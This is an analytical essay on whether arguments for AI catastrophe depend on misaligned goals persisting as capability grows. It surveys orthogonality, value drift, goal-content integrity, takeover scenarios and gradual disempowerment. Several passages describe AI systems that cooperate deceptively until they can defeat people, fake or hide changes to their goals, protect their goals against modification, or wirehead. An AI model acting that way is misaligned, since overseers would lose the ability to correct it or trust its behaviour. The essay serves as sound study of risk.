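# Does the argument for AI catastrophe need misaligned goals to stay stable as capability grows?

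## What is the argument, and where do lasting goals enter it?

The argument for AI catastrophe, which has several versions, is that an AI system far more capable than people could have goals that conflict with human survival, and that people might be unable to stop it from acting on them. Philosophers and AI researchers have debated this argument for decades, mostly focusing on how capable such systems could become and how people could give them good goals. They have paid less attention to whether a system's goals would last.

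In many versions of the argument, an AI system acquires a bad goal while it is still weak, perhaps because its training rewarded something slightly different from what its developers wanted. The system can't do much at first, so nothing terrible happens. Later it becomes powerful and acts on the goal. These versions need something to connect the early goal with the later power, and the simplest link is that the goal persists. But the system could lose the goal as it learns or is retrained, and a capable enough system might rewrite itself or reconsider its goals. It could also replace the goal with a different bad one, in which case the danger would remain.

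A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because that helps it achieve a final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a philosophy paper that much of the later debate builds on, Bostrom (2012) imagines a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It would also seek computers and energy, but only to calculate more decimals.

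Misalignment is harder to define. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applies the word to behaviour that designers did not intend and that comes from problems with a system's objectives. On this usage, a trading program that tries to make money but guesses wrong about a stock is incompetent, not misaligned. Other writers apply the word to goals that are undesirable from a human point of view. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of the argument, points out that this definition would include a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea, though nobody expects such a system to end the world.

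A dangerous goal, a narrower term than a misaligned goal, is a final goal that would lead a sufficiently powerful agent to do catastrophic harm. A benevolent goal gives human welfare enough weight that a very powerful agent with that goal would be safe. Decisive capability is enough power to disempower humanity without anyone being able to stop it. The kind of catastrophe at issue requires a dangerous goal and decisive capability at the same time.

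### Two versions of the argument

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which here means a risk of human extinction. The first premise draws on an idea from I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Müller and Cannon themselves reject the argument because they think its two premises rely on different notions of intelligence.

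Neither premise specifies how long a goal lasts, and the conclusion is only that superintelligent AI poses a *risk*. An uncontrollable machine that could have a murderous goal is a risk however it acquired that goal, even if its developers put it there the day before. Read this way, the argument doesn't require goals to persist, but it also doesn't show how likely the bad outcome is. Estimating that likelihood requires explaining where the machine's goals would come from. The usual explanation starts with training, when the machine was weaker, and so depends on the goals persisting as it becomes more capable.

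Carlsmith's version has more steps and therefore more places where time can matter. Thorstad restates it with a label for each premise. By 2070:

1. Possibility: it will become possible and affordable to build relevantly powerful and agentic AI systems.
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment Difficulty: aligned systems of this kind will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
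4. Power-Seeking: some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. Disempowerment: the problem will scale until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

In the original, each premise is conditional on those before it, a detail Thorstad omits. The AI systems in the argument outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power would help those plans. "High-impact" means something like a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith put the chance that all the premises hold at about 5 percent in April 2021 and at more than 10 percent a year later.

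The fourth premise rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. Money, computing power and continued existence help with almost any goal, and Bostrom argues that keeping one's final goals unchanged does too. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but he denies that anyone has shown that AI systems would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity, since agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one.

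Carlsmith's version of the argument requires less persistence from a bad goal than the story in which a weak system grows powerful. His systems are already formidable when people deploy them, and he puts less weight than some earlier writers on runaway self-improvement or on a single system taking over the world. The faulty objective has to last from training until the system meets a situation in which it seeks power. The scaling in the fifth premise comes after that and could take a while. But that premise counts the power-seeking of many systems "in aggregate", and its wording doesn't require one system, or one goal, to drive the process from beginning to end.

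Carlsmith calls a system "fully aligned" if it would not engage in misaligned behaviour in response to any physically possible input. A system fails this test if some input would make it more capable and, as a result, misaligned. The test does not cover direct changes to the system's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine what it does. Carlsmith compares this to a soldier's loyalty, which need not withstand arbitrary brain surgery. A system could therefore pass the test today and become dangerous after being retrained tomorrow, even if today's assessment was correct.

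### What the orthogonality thesis covers

The second premise of the short argument is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. It is a claim about which agents are possible, though readers easily take it for a claim about lasting goals. It holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so there is no contradiction in a brilliant agent whose final goal is to count grains of sand. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, where each point stands for a logically possible agent, apart from a few odd cases.

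If the orthogonality thesis is true, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist. It does not follow that a less intelligent paperclip maximiser would still want paperclips after being made more and more intelligent. The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and an agent's goals might change as its intelligence grows.

Bostrom recognised this, writing, "For minds that can modify themselves, there may also be dynamical constraints". His example is an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defends the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* but says more bluntly that it is false if taken literally. He declines to argue that intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense", and defends the thesis only as a claim about "possible states".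 He accepts that an agent that wanted to be less efficient could start at any level of intelligence, but finds it hard to see how it would have become intelligent in the first place.

Müller and Cannon read more into the orthogonality thesis than Bostrom and Armstrong defend. They call it "crucial for orthogonality" that a system receives its objectives from outside and that these "remain stable" however good the system becomes at reaching them. Their description does fit a standard way of thinking about AI, in which engineers write down an objective and a machine optimises it.

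Some stronger formulations of the orthogonality thesis also cover whether an agent can keep its goals over time. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a weak form on which a paperclip-maximising agent exists somewhere among all possible designs. On the strong form, such an agent needs no special twist or inefficiency, and wanting paperclips adds no difficulty beyond that of making them. The strong form would be false if the agent had special difficulty working out how to keep pursuing paperclips, or what kind of successor would also pursue them. It therefore implies that an agent can keep almost any goal without extra difficulty. It does not imply that every agent will, and the entry allows that some agents' apparent goals may shift as their intelligence grows.

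An agent's environment can matter too. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong form of the thesis, in which more or less any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any given environment, from a weak form, in which each pairing is possible in at least one environment. An agent whose circumstances gave it reason to rewrite its own goal would be a counterexample to the strong form but not to the weak one.

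*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, is mainly about the difference between which minds are possible and which are likely to develop. It grants that weird minds are possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality with it. But it rejects the expectation that a reflective, self-improving mind would stay bound to a thin goal that emerged in training. According to the post, arguments for doom usually depend on that expectation. This is a fair challenge to the story in which a weak system becomes more capable over time. It has less force against Carlsmith's version, where the systems are capable from the start, and the post concedes that a stupid objective might only need to "win once".

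### How a system's goals might change

Value drift is change in an agent's final goals over time, whether or not anyone intends it. Goal stability means that the final goals stay the same, whatever the reason.

Developers are the most familiar source of drift. They train a system, find faults in it and train it again, and each round alters its weights. Carlsmith warns in a footnote that designers trying to improve a system should worry about altering its objectives in the process. Retraining may remove a dangerous goal or produce one in a system that had none. A system can also keep learning from experience after it goes into use, and may end up with goals that no developer chose. Bostrom raises a similar worry about a digital copy of a human brain, whose inherited values could become corrupted during "subsequent operation and enhancement".

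A more capable system might change its goals itself. Self-modification includes both an agent changing its own code, weights or goals and an agent building a successor to replace it. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) treats stability under self-modification as the engineering problem of strongly biasing a system against changing its top-level goals without crippling its ability to improve. It also develops an alternative design that steers the system toward moderated change in its goals. Both approaches presuppose that intelligence does not automatically make goals stable.

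When an AI system builds a successor, it is less clear what counts as a change of goal, because the old system may keep its own goal and still hand its power to a system with a different one. Carlsmith leaves this case aside. If system A builds a misaligned system B, and the fault does not lie in A's objectives, he does not count it against A's alignment, though he grants that it may still be a problem.

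The remaining route is reflection, in which an agent examines its goals and revises them based on its conclusions. People do this, but they also change their final goals on purpose without finding anything wrong with the old ones. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly care for children but decides to have one, foreseeing that they will come to value the child for its own sake.

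Much of what looks like a change in an agent's final goal is only a change in its subgoals, which agents drop whenever they learn of a better means. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine might cooperate with people for years because cooperation yields the most decimals of pi, then turn on them once it expects destroying them to yield more. Its final goal would have been the same, and dangerous, from the start, though an onlooker would think a good goal had gone bad.

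An agent can also change its mind about what its goal is. Bostrom notes that people often do not know precisely what their final values are, and that they revise their beliefs about them as they come to know themselves better. Some AI designs depend on this kind of revision. Carlsmith describes the researcher Paul Christiano's notion of "intent alignment", on which a system tries to do what a certain person wants and so needs a hypothesis about what that is. If the system has been growing apples for her and learns that she prefers oranges, it switches to oranges, but its final goal is still to do what she wants. A system that stopped valuing apples for their own sake and began valuing oranges for their own sake would also switch, but its final goal would have drifted.

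One kind of case is hard to sort this way. An agent defines its goals in terms of its own picture of the world, and when that picture changes, the old terms may no longer match anything exactly. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent might then rewrite its representation of the goal to carry it over into the new picture. There may be no clear answer to whether the result is the same goal or only a closely related one.

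## How long would a misaligned goal have to last?

A system's final goal can change without making anyone safer. A paperclip maximiser whose goal changed to making staples would have undergone value drift but would be just as dangerous. So the claim that a misaligned goal has to last can mean several things, some far more demanding than others.

Let g(t) be a system's final goal at time t, and let D be the set of dangerous goals. The system first has a dangerous goal at time t₀ and gains decisive capability at time T. It then needs some further period, h, to do harm that nobody can undo. The argument for catastrophe might require any of the following:

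- (a) The original goal lasts forever: g(t) = g(t₀) at every time after t₀.
- (b) The original goal lasts until the system has power: g(t) = g(t₀) at every time from t₀ to T.
- (c) The system has some dangerous goal when it gains power: g(T) is in D, whatever the system wanted before.
- (d) The system goes on having a dangerous goal until the harm is done: g(t) is in D at every time after T up to T + h, though it need not be the same goal throughout.

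### One timeline under all four requirements

Suppose developers train a system to run factories, and in year 0 it finishes training with the final goal of making as many machine parts as possible. In year 2 they retrain it, and its final goal becomes having as much factory floor as possible. It gains decisive capability in year 5. By year 6 its factories have made the planet uninhabitable and everyone is dead. In year 10, after long reflection, it comes to care about human welfare.

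The original goal lasted only two years, so (a) and (b) are false. But the system had a dangerous goal in year 5 and still had it in year 6, so (c) and (d) are true, and humanity is extinct. The table compares this history with three variations.

| The system's goals | (a) | (b) | (c) | (d) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New dangerous goal in year 2, benevolent from year 10 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Extinction in year 6 |
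| Same dangerous goal forever | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Extinction in year 6 |
| Same dangerous goal until six months after T, then benevolent | No | Yes | Yes | No | Harm begun but not finished |
| New dangerous goal in year 2, benevolent from year 4 | No | No | No | No | No catastrophe from this system |

Extinction follows in the two cases where (c) and (d) both hold, because a system that has both a dangerous goal and decisive capability for long enough will, by definition, do the harm. The first case shows that requirement (b) isn't necessary for extinction, and the third shows that it isn't sufficient.

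A system that switched between dangerous goals every week might never finish a project, which would make h longer. But land, energy and computers are useful both for making parts and for building factories, so the system would start on each new goal with whatever it had gathered under the last one. People could therefore lose everything even if the system never completed any of its projects.

Even (c) is slightly stronger than necessary. A system could gain power with a benevolent goal, drift into D twenty years later, and stay there long enough to produce the same result. The catastrophe requires a dangerous period of length h that begins at T *or later*. A good goal at T therefore protects people only as long as the system keeps it.

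Some published versions of the argument mention duration. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, includes among the preconditions that some AI systems will "pursue goals consistently over long time periods". A system needs something like this to carry out a long plan, but it could meet the condition by holding one goal for two years and a different one for the next eight. Hadshar and Carlsmith both also say that humanity's disempowerment must be permanent. This differs from (a) because it is a condition on what happens to people. Human extinction, for example, would be permanent even if the system's goals later changed.

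### What could an AI that turned benevolent still repair?

How much (d) requires depends on how quickly the harm becomes irreversible, which depends on the kind of harm. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, roughly guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people now alive would die in expectation, and the chance of literal extinction would be around 25 percent. It calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. One especially contested input is the chance that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. Redwood Research puts it at perhaps 85 percent, while a reader who replied to the notes said they could not honestly go above 10 to 15 percent.

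The timing of the deaths matters more here than the totals. AIs might kill many people to win the takeover or to hold on to power, and earlier failed attempts might kill more. For these deaths h is close to zero, and some of them come before T, so a change in the AIs' goals a month later would be too late to prevent them.

Other deaths would follow from industrial expansion if, for example, the AIs boiled the oceans or took the biosphere apart for materials. That would take longer, so a system that changed its goals before the expansion had gone far could still prevent those deaths. It wouldn't have to become very benevolent. Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually reach. A slight shift in goals at the right moment might therefore prevent extinction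 but still leave the survivors with no say in anything.

If humans are disempowered but survive, much more can be repaired than after extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. The paper scores human influence from 0 to 1 and treats the probability that a loss is permanent as a separate quantity, because a low score today does not show that people can never recover. An AI that had taken control could later become benevolent and hand control back, so whether people had permanently lost power in year 5 might depend on the AI's goals in year 50.

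Even then, it could not restore everything. People who lived and died under the AI's rule would not get their lives back. Redwood Research counts it as a death if an AI changes someone without consent so much that they are in effect a different person, and a later AI could reverse that only if it had a record of who they had been. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence without rivals would send self-replicating probes into space to gather resources, and probes launched under the old goal might be impossible to recall. A system that predicted its goal would change might even arrange for the damage to continue afterward.

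Requirement (a) matters for claims about the very long future. An AI would still be turning distant galaxies into computers for calculating pi a hundred million years from now only if its goal lasted that long, perhaps through some form of lock-in. If the goal drifted after a thousand years, that prediction would be wrong, but the AI would have killed people long before then.

Carlsmith's last premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, adds a complication. By this he means, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that civilisation could realistically have. He follows the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which counts any new kinds of moral agents as part of "humanity". An AI that killed everyone and later became benevolent might then create a splendid civilisation of its own, so it isn't obvious that the future as a whole would be lost.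 Carlsmith notes in a footnote that good futures would in one sense stay "open" to AI systems that could choose them, just as it is open to him to jump out of a window, though he won't. If we measure the loss by expected value instead, we have to include the chance that the AI's goals will later improve. Whether bad goals would persist after T therefore matters to someone who cares mainly about the long-run future, while (c) and (d) are enough for someone who cares mainly about people alive today.

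### Stability as evidence

A critic can accept all this and still say that the argument depends on stable goals, because the usual reasons for expecting a dangerous goal in year 5 come from how developers train systems now. If goals drift, those reasons weaken with each round of retraining and year of learning. The catastrophe could then happen without (b), but there may be no reason to expect it unless (b) holds.

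Bostrom gives three methods for predicting a superintelligence's motives. The first is to infer the goal from what competent designers intended, which works only if they have built the system so that it "stably pursues" that goal. The second, for a digital copy of a human brain, is to infer the motives from those of the person copied, which works only if later enhancement leaves them intact. The third is to work out which instrumental goals would serve almost any final goal. Only the third works without knowing whether the final goal has lasted, and it predicts that the system would seek resources but not what it would do with them.

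Robin Hanson, an economist who doubts the argument, thinks it requires *unstable* goals. His article *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), excerpted in a forum post by Panickssery (2023), lists the assumptions behind the story of an AI that rapidly improves itself and takes over. One is that the AI's goals "change radically over this growth period". Hanson doubts that values typically change like that, and thinks owners who test and monitor their AIs would notice. He expects the early goals to be acceptable because the organisations that make AIs, along with their customers, roughly choose the values and bear most of the consequences of mistakes.

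Hanson made a similar charge in a later Quillette article. *Problems with Robin Hanson’s Quillette Article On AI* answers that he has the argument backwards. On this account, the AI lacks human values from the start, because nobody knows how to build one that has them. Like Bostrom's pi-calculating machine, it cooperates until it is strong enough to defeat people, and its final goal never changes.

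In Hanson's account, g starts outside D and someone has to explain how it gets in, while in the reply g starts inside D and stays there. Either account would satisfy (c). Stability makes catastrophe less likely if Hanson is right about the early goals and more likely if his critic is, so evidence that AI systems keep their goals is of little use to someone who doesn't know what those goals are.

If defenders of the argument give up on persistence, they have to show that the goals a system is likely to have at T are mostly dangerous, however it acquired them. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* supplies part of that case. It argues that developers train AI systems by rewarding outward behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour, so by default a system ends up pursuing something unintended. The argument does not depend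 on which unintended goal that is. A commenter on *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI* similarly says they are "pretty agnostic" about whether AIs will pursue the easily measured objectives used in training or unrelated values that arise along the way, because it doesn't seem to matter much.

If the training method is at fault, every new round of training gives a new reason to expect a bad goal. In the factory example, whatever made a dangerous goal likely in year 0 would make one likely again in year 2, even though the first goal had vanished. A dangerous goal therefore doesn't have to last, as long as the flawed method stays in use. This seems to be the best way to support (c) without (b), though it covers only drift that comes from retraining. If a system changes its goals by reflecting on them, or by learning in use, a flaw in its developers' methods is much weaker evidence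 about which goals it will end up with.

An unintended goal is also not necessarily dangerous. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* questions whether economic pressure and training favour the kind of goal-directedness that produces a zealous drive to control the universe. A system might have a goal it can easily satisfy, or care only about the near future. If many of the goals likely at T are like that, D is smaller than the term "unintended goals" suggests. The effect of drift on the danger then depends on how often goals leave D and how often they enter it.

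Goals might also start unstable and settle later. A commenter on *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* attributes this expectation to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the argument. On this view, a process that keeps aiming at the same thing steers the future more effectively, so systems tend to become more stable as they change. If so, the goal that matters is the one the system has when it settles. Evidence about its goals would be weak until then but could be strong afterward.

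### Armstrong's version of the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, so it doesn't help predict g(T). Armstrong defends a more relevant version, which is about agents that people could make. He argues that if people can make superintelligent AIs at all, there is extremely little constraint on the final goals of those they could "directly or indirectly build". The word "indirectly" matters because a superintelligence would probably emerge from a longer process, such as directed evolution, repeated self-improvement or design by a committee of other AIs. That process might be unable to produce agents with certain goals, even if such agents are possible in principle.

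Armstrong argues mainly against convergence, the view that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. He starts from the premise that, for almost any goal G, a superintelligence with that goal can exist, and so can a builder with that goal who is able to make a superintelligence. The builder would want its creation to share G, since otherwise G would be less likely to come about. The same goes for a system that improves itself step by step. If convergence were true, all these builders would fail, even those who knew about it and did everything they could to avoid it. Armstrong finds this very unlikely, though he grants that his arguments only make his thesis more likely for agents people could build and do not prove it.

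The argument relies on goals being preserved, but only by builders who try to preserve them. It makes it plausible that a system could reach T with nearly any goal in D by at least one route. It doesn't show that most routes lead there, or that a system that picked up a goal by accident in training would keep it. Unlike Armstrong's builders, a half-trained neural network might neither know what it wants nor work to protect it.

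Armstrong also asks why goals should converge if the intended ones get lost. Accidents and faulty implementation might just as well scatter goals over a wider range than before. This helps someone who defends (c) without persistence, because it means that instability alone is no reason to expect benevolence.

### Power-seeking without a lasting goal

Armstrong describes a way to advance a goal, G, that no superintelligence has as a final goal. An operator offers a moral, human-loving AI a large enough reward to pursue G for one day, then switches it off before delivering the reward and starts a fresh copy the next morning. G advances every day, though each copy pursues it only for the reward. The operator, however, still has a lasting aim.

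Some alignment researchers think the danger doesn't require any continuity of goals. Even if an AI model started every session with a different final goal, instrumental convergence means that each instance could still independently conclude that it should seek power. On this view, g(t) could keep changing indefinitely and still fall in D nearly every time.

Other researchers disagree. They argue that if developers could set an AI's goal for each session, they could also set constraints, such as an overriding instruction never to do anything its creators would disapprove of if they fully understood its intentions and the consequences. Much of the difficulty of alignment, they say, comes from not knowing how to give an AI specific goals, and a system that took its goals from written instructions would largely solve that problem. Who is right therefore depends on why the goals vary. If developers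 choose the goals and the system complies, they can rule out power-seeking too, but if the goals vary for reasons nobody controls, a constraint might hold in one session and fail in the next.

Even if each instance rediscovers that power is useful, power may not accumulate across instances. An instance that only wants to finish a task within the hour has little use for a data centre it could control next year. Instances with longer-range goals could leave behind money or access to other computers, and a successor that wanted something different could use them. But an instance that understood this would have a reason to stop its successor, which would use the resources for a different goal. Instances with unrelated goals might also fight each other for power.

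### Many AIs and no single moment of takeover

Requirements (c) and (d) describe one system that gains decisive capability at a definite time. Several recent accounts have no such moment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation through steady improvements in AI, without any coordinated attempt by AIs to seize power. Companies replace workers with AI because it is profitable, then use their growing wealth to push governments and public opinion towards more replacement. Meanwhile, institutions come to depend less on people. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, for instance, no longer relies on its citizens in the same way.

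*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that dependence on AI would reinforce itself. Once AI sets the pace of business, firms need more AI to keep up, and eventually nobody can remove it from markets, infrastructure or the military without risking collapse or defeat. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this kind of loss of control as one that no single agent causes through a single defining event. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes the process they predict as a "systemic drift" in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests. This could happen even if the AIs' own goals never changed.

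Hanson, too, thinks the shift could happen lawfully. AIs might save more patiently than people, produce more, or protect their property better, and so own a growing share of the world's wealth. People could live comfortably but no longer be central to running civilisation.

If some of the AIs in such a world have dangerous goals, it is natural to replace g(t) with the share of power that systems with goals in D hold at time t. That share could keep growing even if no individual system kept its goal for long, because companies would replace old models with new ones that had similar faults. But a system that waits for a good time to seek power has to keep its dangerous goal while it waits. Carlsmith suggests that misaligned systems with long-term objectives might behave well for a long time after deployment, and seek power only once other misaligned systems had disrupted society enough to make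 it worth the risk. The longer they wait, the more chances developers have to retrain them. People would also have time to respond, and Carlsmith expects that serious incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements.

In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people could lose control even if no AI had dangerous goals and each did what its owner intended. This is why they say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient. That outcome requires neither (c) nor (d), but the economic pressure to hand over more decisions has to last.

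A late improvement in one AI's goals would also help less here than in the case of a single ruler, because one AI among millions can give back only the power it holds. If it gave up profits to do so, its competitors might take its place.

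## Would a capable agent protect its final goals?

A dangerous goal could last because the agent that has it protects it. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that self-improving AI systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions, and that almost all of them will protect those functions from modification. A utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events, and the agent tries to make that number as high as it can. Omohundro called protecting the function a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

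Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to act on its present final goals in the future if it still has them, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. He calls this instrumental goal "goal-content integrity."

Suppose an AI that maximises paperclips considers maximising thumbtacks instead. Because it hasn't switched yet, it would judge each goal by how many paperclips would result from pursuing it. Keeping its current goal will usually lead to more. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström present this argument in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, though most of their paper is about exceptions to it.

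The paperclip maximiser protects its goal because it has worked out that its future goals will affect how many paperclips there are. The argument therefore covers only agents that plan ahead and can foresee what a change in their goals would do. Such agents don't have to be fond of their goals or feel any urge to defend them. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for this reason, pointing out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

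Bostrom thinks protecting final goals, which he calls goal-content integrity, is in a sense more basic than survival. A program whose goal is to make paperclips might have no reason to avoid deletion if an exact copy carried on, since the copy would make the paperclips. He imagines populations of programs that swap memories and skills so freely that it would make more sense to track goals than individuals. A dangerous goal could then outlast the system that first had it, and so could a benevolent one, because a benevolent agent would have the same reason to protect its goal.

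### Reasons to change a goal

Bostrom describes four situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose. The first is social signalling. If others can see an agent's goals, they may refuse to deal with it unless those goals change, so an agent that nobody trusts to keep a bargain might make keeping its bargains a final goal and let others check that it had. Second, an agent might change its goals to please or frustrate others who have preferences about them. Third, an agent may have goals about its own goals, such as wanting to become the kind of agent that acts from compassion. Finally, an agent may do better to delete part of its utility function if storing that part takes a lot of memory or processing and it will almost certainly never affect a decision.

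In each case the agent judges the change by its present goals, as the paperclip maximiser did with thumbtacks. It reaches a different conclusion because the change itself gives the agent something it already values.

Philosophers have discussed the signalling case in work on human choice. MacIntosh, in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, considers situations in which other people will treat you well only if you don't choose whatever best satisfies your current preferences. David Gauthier's solution is to adopt a disposition that constrains your choices, while MacIntosh's is to revise the preferences themselves. An AI in such a situation might have both options. If it could bind itself to keep a promise, and others could see that it had, it would gain their trust without changing its final goal.

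Miller and colleagues apply the idea to blackmail. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a gang threatens to destroy a million paperclips unless the paperclip maximiser hands over enough steel to make 100,000. If the threat is credible, handing over the steel is the better choice, but other gangs will learn that threats work. The maximiser could instead rewrite its utility function so that giving in to blackmail is worse than any loss of paperclips, and let everyone see the new version. A gang that believed the change was real would gain nothing by threatening it. Judged by the original utility function, the change loses paperclips only if someone carries out a threat anyway. A one-in-ten chance of losing a million paperclips is as bad as a certain loss of 100,000, so if the alternative is giving in once, the change is worthwhile as long as that chance is below one in ten.

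However, blackmail is hard to define. Miller and colleagues compare it with a barista refusing to sell a latte for less than $3.95. An AI that ruled out giving in to threats might inadvertently rule out ordinary purchases or useful bribes too.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser's final goal changes so that it ignores blackmail. The new goal is still dangerous, and people have lost one way to influence the agent.

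Other changes could make a system safer. In a story that opens the paper, a paperclip maximiser reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to care about their welfare, but they would have no reason to believe it, since it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires, and later adds human flourishing. It also makes its code easier to understand, so that the programmers can see the change is real. As a result, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes powerful enough to do so.

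Miller and colleagues give three conditions that would probably hold in most such cases:

1. The AI expects the change to leave it better off by its old utility function.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

An AI that quickly became much more powerful than everyone else would not meet condition 2, and Miller and colleagues expect it to keep its goal. The signalling exception therefore applies mainly before T, when a system gains decisive capability. Even before T, the AI would serve its old goal better if it could fake the change or hide code that would later reverse it. People could rely on the exception only if they could tell a real change from a fake one.

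A series of sensible changes can also leave an agent with a goal it would originally have rejected. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and to build trust, each adopts a goal that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared standard, enough extra thumbtacks can make up for having no paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. Miller and colleagues suggest that its first change should have included a rule against any later change that was worse by its original goal. But such a rule would have made it a less trustworthy ally, because a partner wants to know that the new goal will hold even when dropping it would better serve the old one.

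If many AIs of similar ability competed for scarce resources, and falling slightly behind meant destruction, they might give up nearly all their original goals for ones that helped them influence each other. Miller and colleagues think they could all end up with almost the same utility function. Their values would have drifted a long way, but the competition would favour human welfare only if the AIs needed something from people.

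### Three agents and a chess game

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) state Omohundro's argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They find that it holds for one kind of agent and fails for two others.

The model divides time into steps. At each step t, the agent acts in the world and also chooses uₜ₊₁, its utility function for the next step, which can be the one it has now or any other. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far. When an agent installs a new utility function, it then follows the policy that is best by that function.

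Everitt and colleagues classify agents by which utility function they use to evaluate the future and which policy they expect to follow then.

A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function, but predicts the future as if its current policy would keep choosing its actions even after it modified itself. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts that modifying itself would change how it acts.

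Let hₖ be the history up to the end of step k. From step t onward, each agent maximises the expected value of a sum over all k ≥ t:

- Hedonistic: Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ), where the present policy π chooses the later actions.
- Ignorant: Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ), where π again chooses the later actions.
- Realistic: Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ), where πₖ, the policy the agent will actually have at step k, chooses the action.

The result for hedonistic agents would be the same if they predicted their future policy correctly.

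The paper's example is an AI that plays chess by typing its moves and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. Everitt and colleagues give no numbers, but some simple ones show how the agents differ.

Let γ be 0.9. A constant score of s at every step is worth s + 0.9s + 0.81s + …, which adds up to s/(1 − 0.9), or 10s. If the AI keeps its goal, it expects to score 0.6 per step. If it switches, it stops trying to win and will score 0.1 per step by the old utility function but 1 per step by the new one. Keeping the goal is worth 6, and switching is worth 1 by the old function and 10 by the new.

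| Agent | Value it gives to keeping the goal | Value it gives to switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

The ignorant agent values both options at 6 because it expects to keep playing good chess after switching. If it switches, it will actually get 1 by its old standard.

Three theorems extend these results beyond chess. By Theorem 14, a hedonistic agent with any history values no policy more than always installing the utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. This is because that policy gives the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the chess example.

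Theorem 15 shows that if two policies, π and π*, differ only in the self-modifications they make after history h, an ignorant agent values them equally. Formally, I(π, h) = I(π*, h), where I is the value the agent gives to a policy. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid a bad modification and might damage itself by accident.

Theorem 16 covers realistic agents and values each action by the agent's original utility function, given how the agent will really behave afterward. It states that if the agent's first policy is optimal by this measure, then at every later step, after any history its own actions can lead to, its current policy chooses an action exactly as good as the one its first policy would have chosen. This holds even if the agent has rewritten itself many times.

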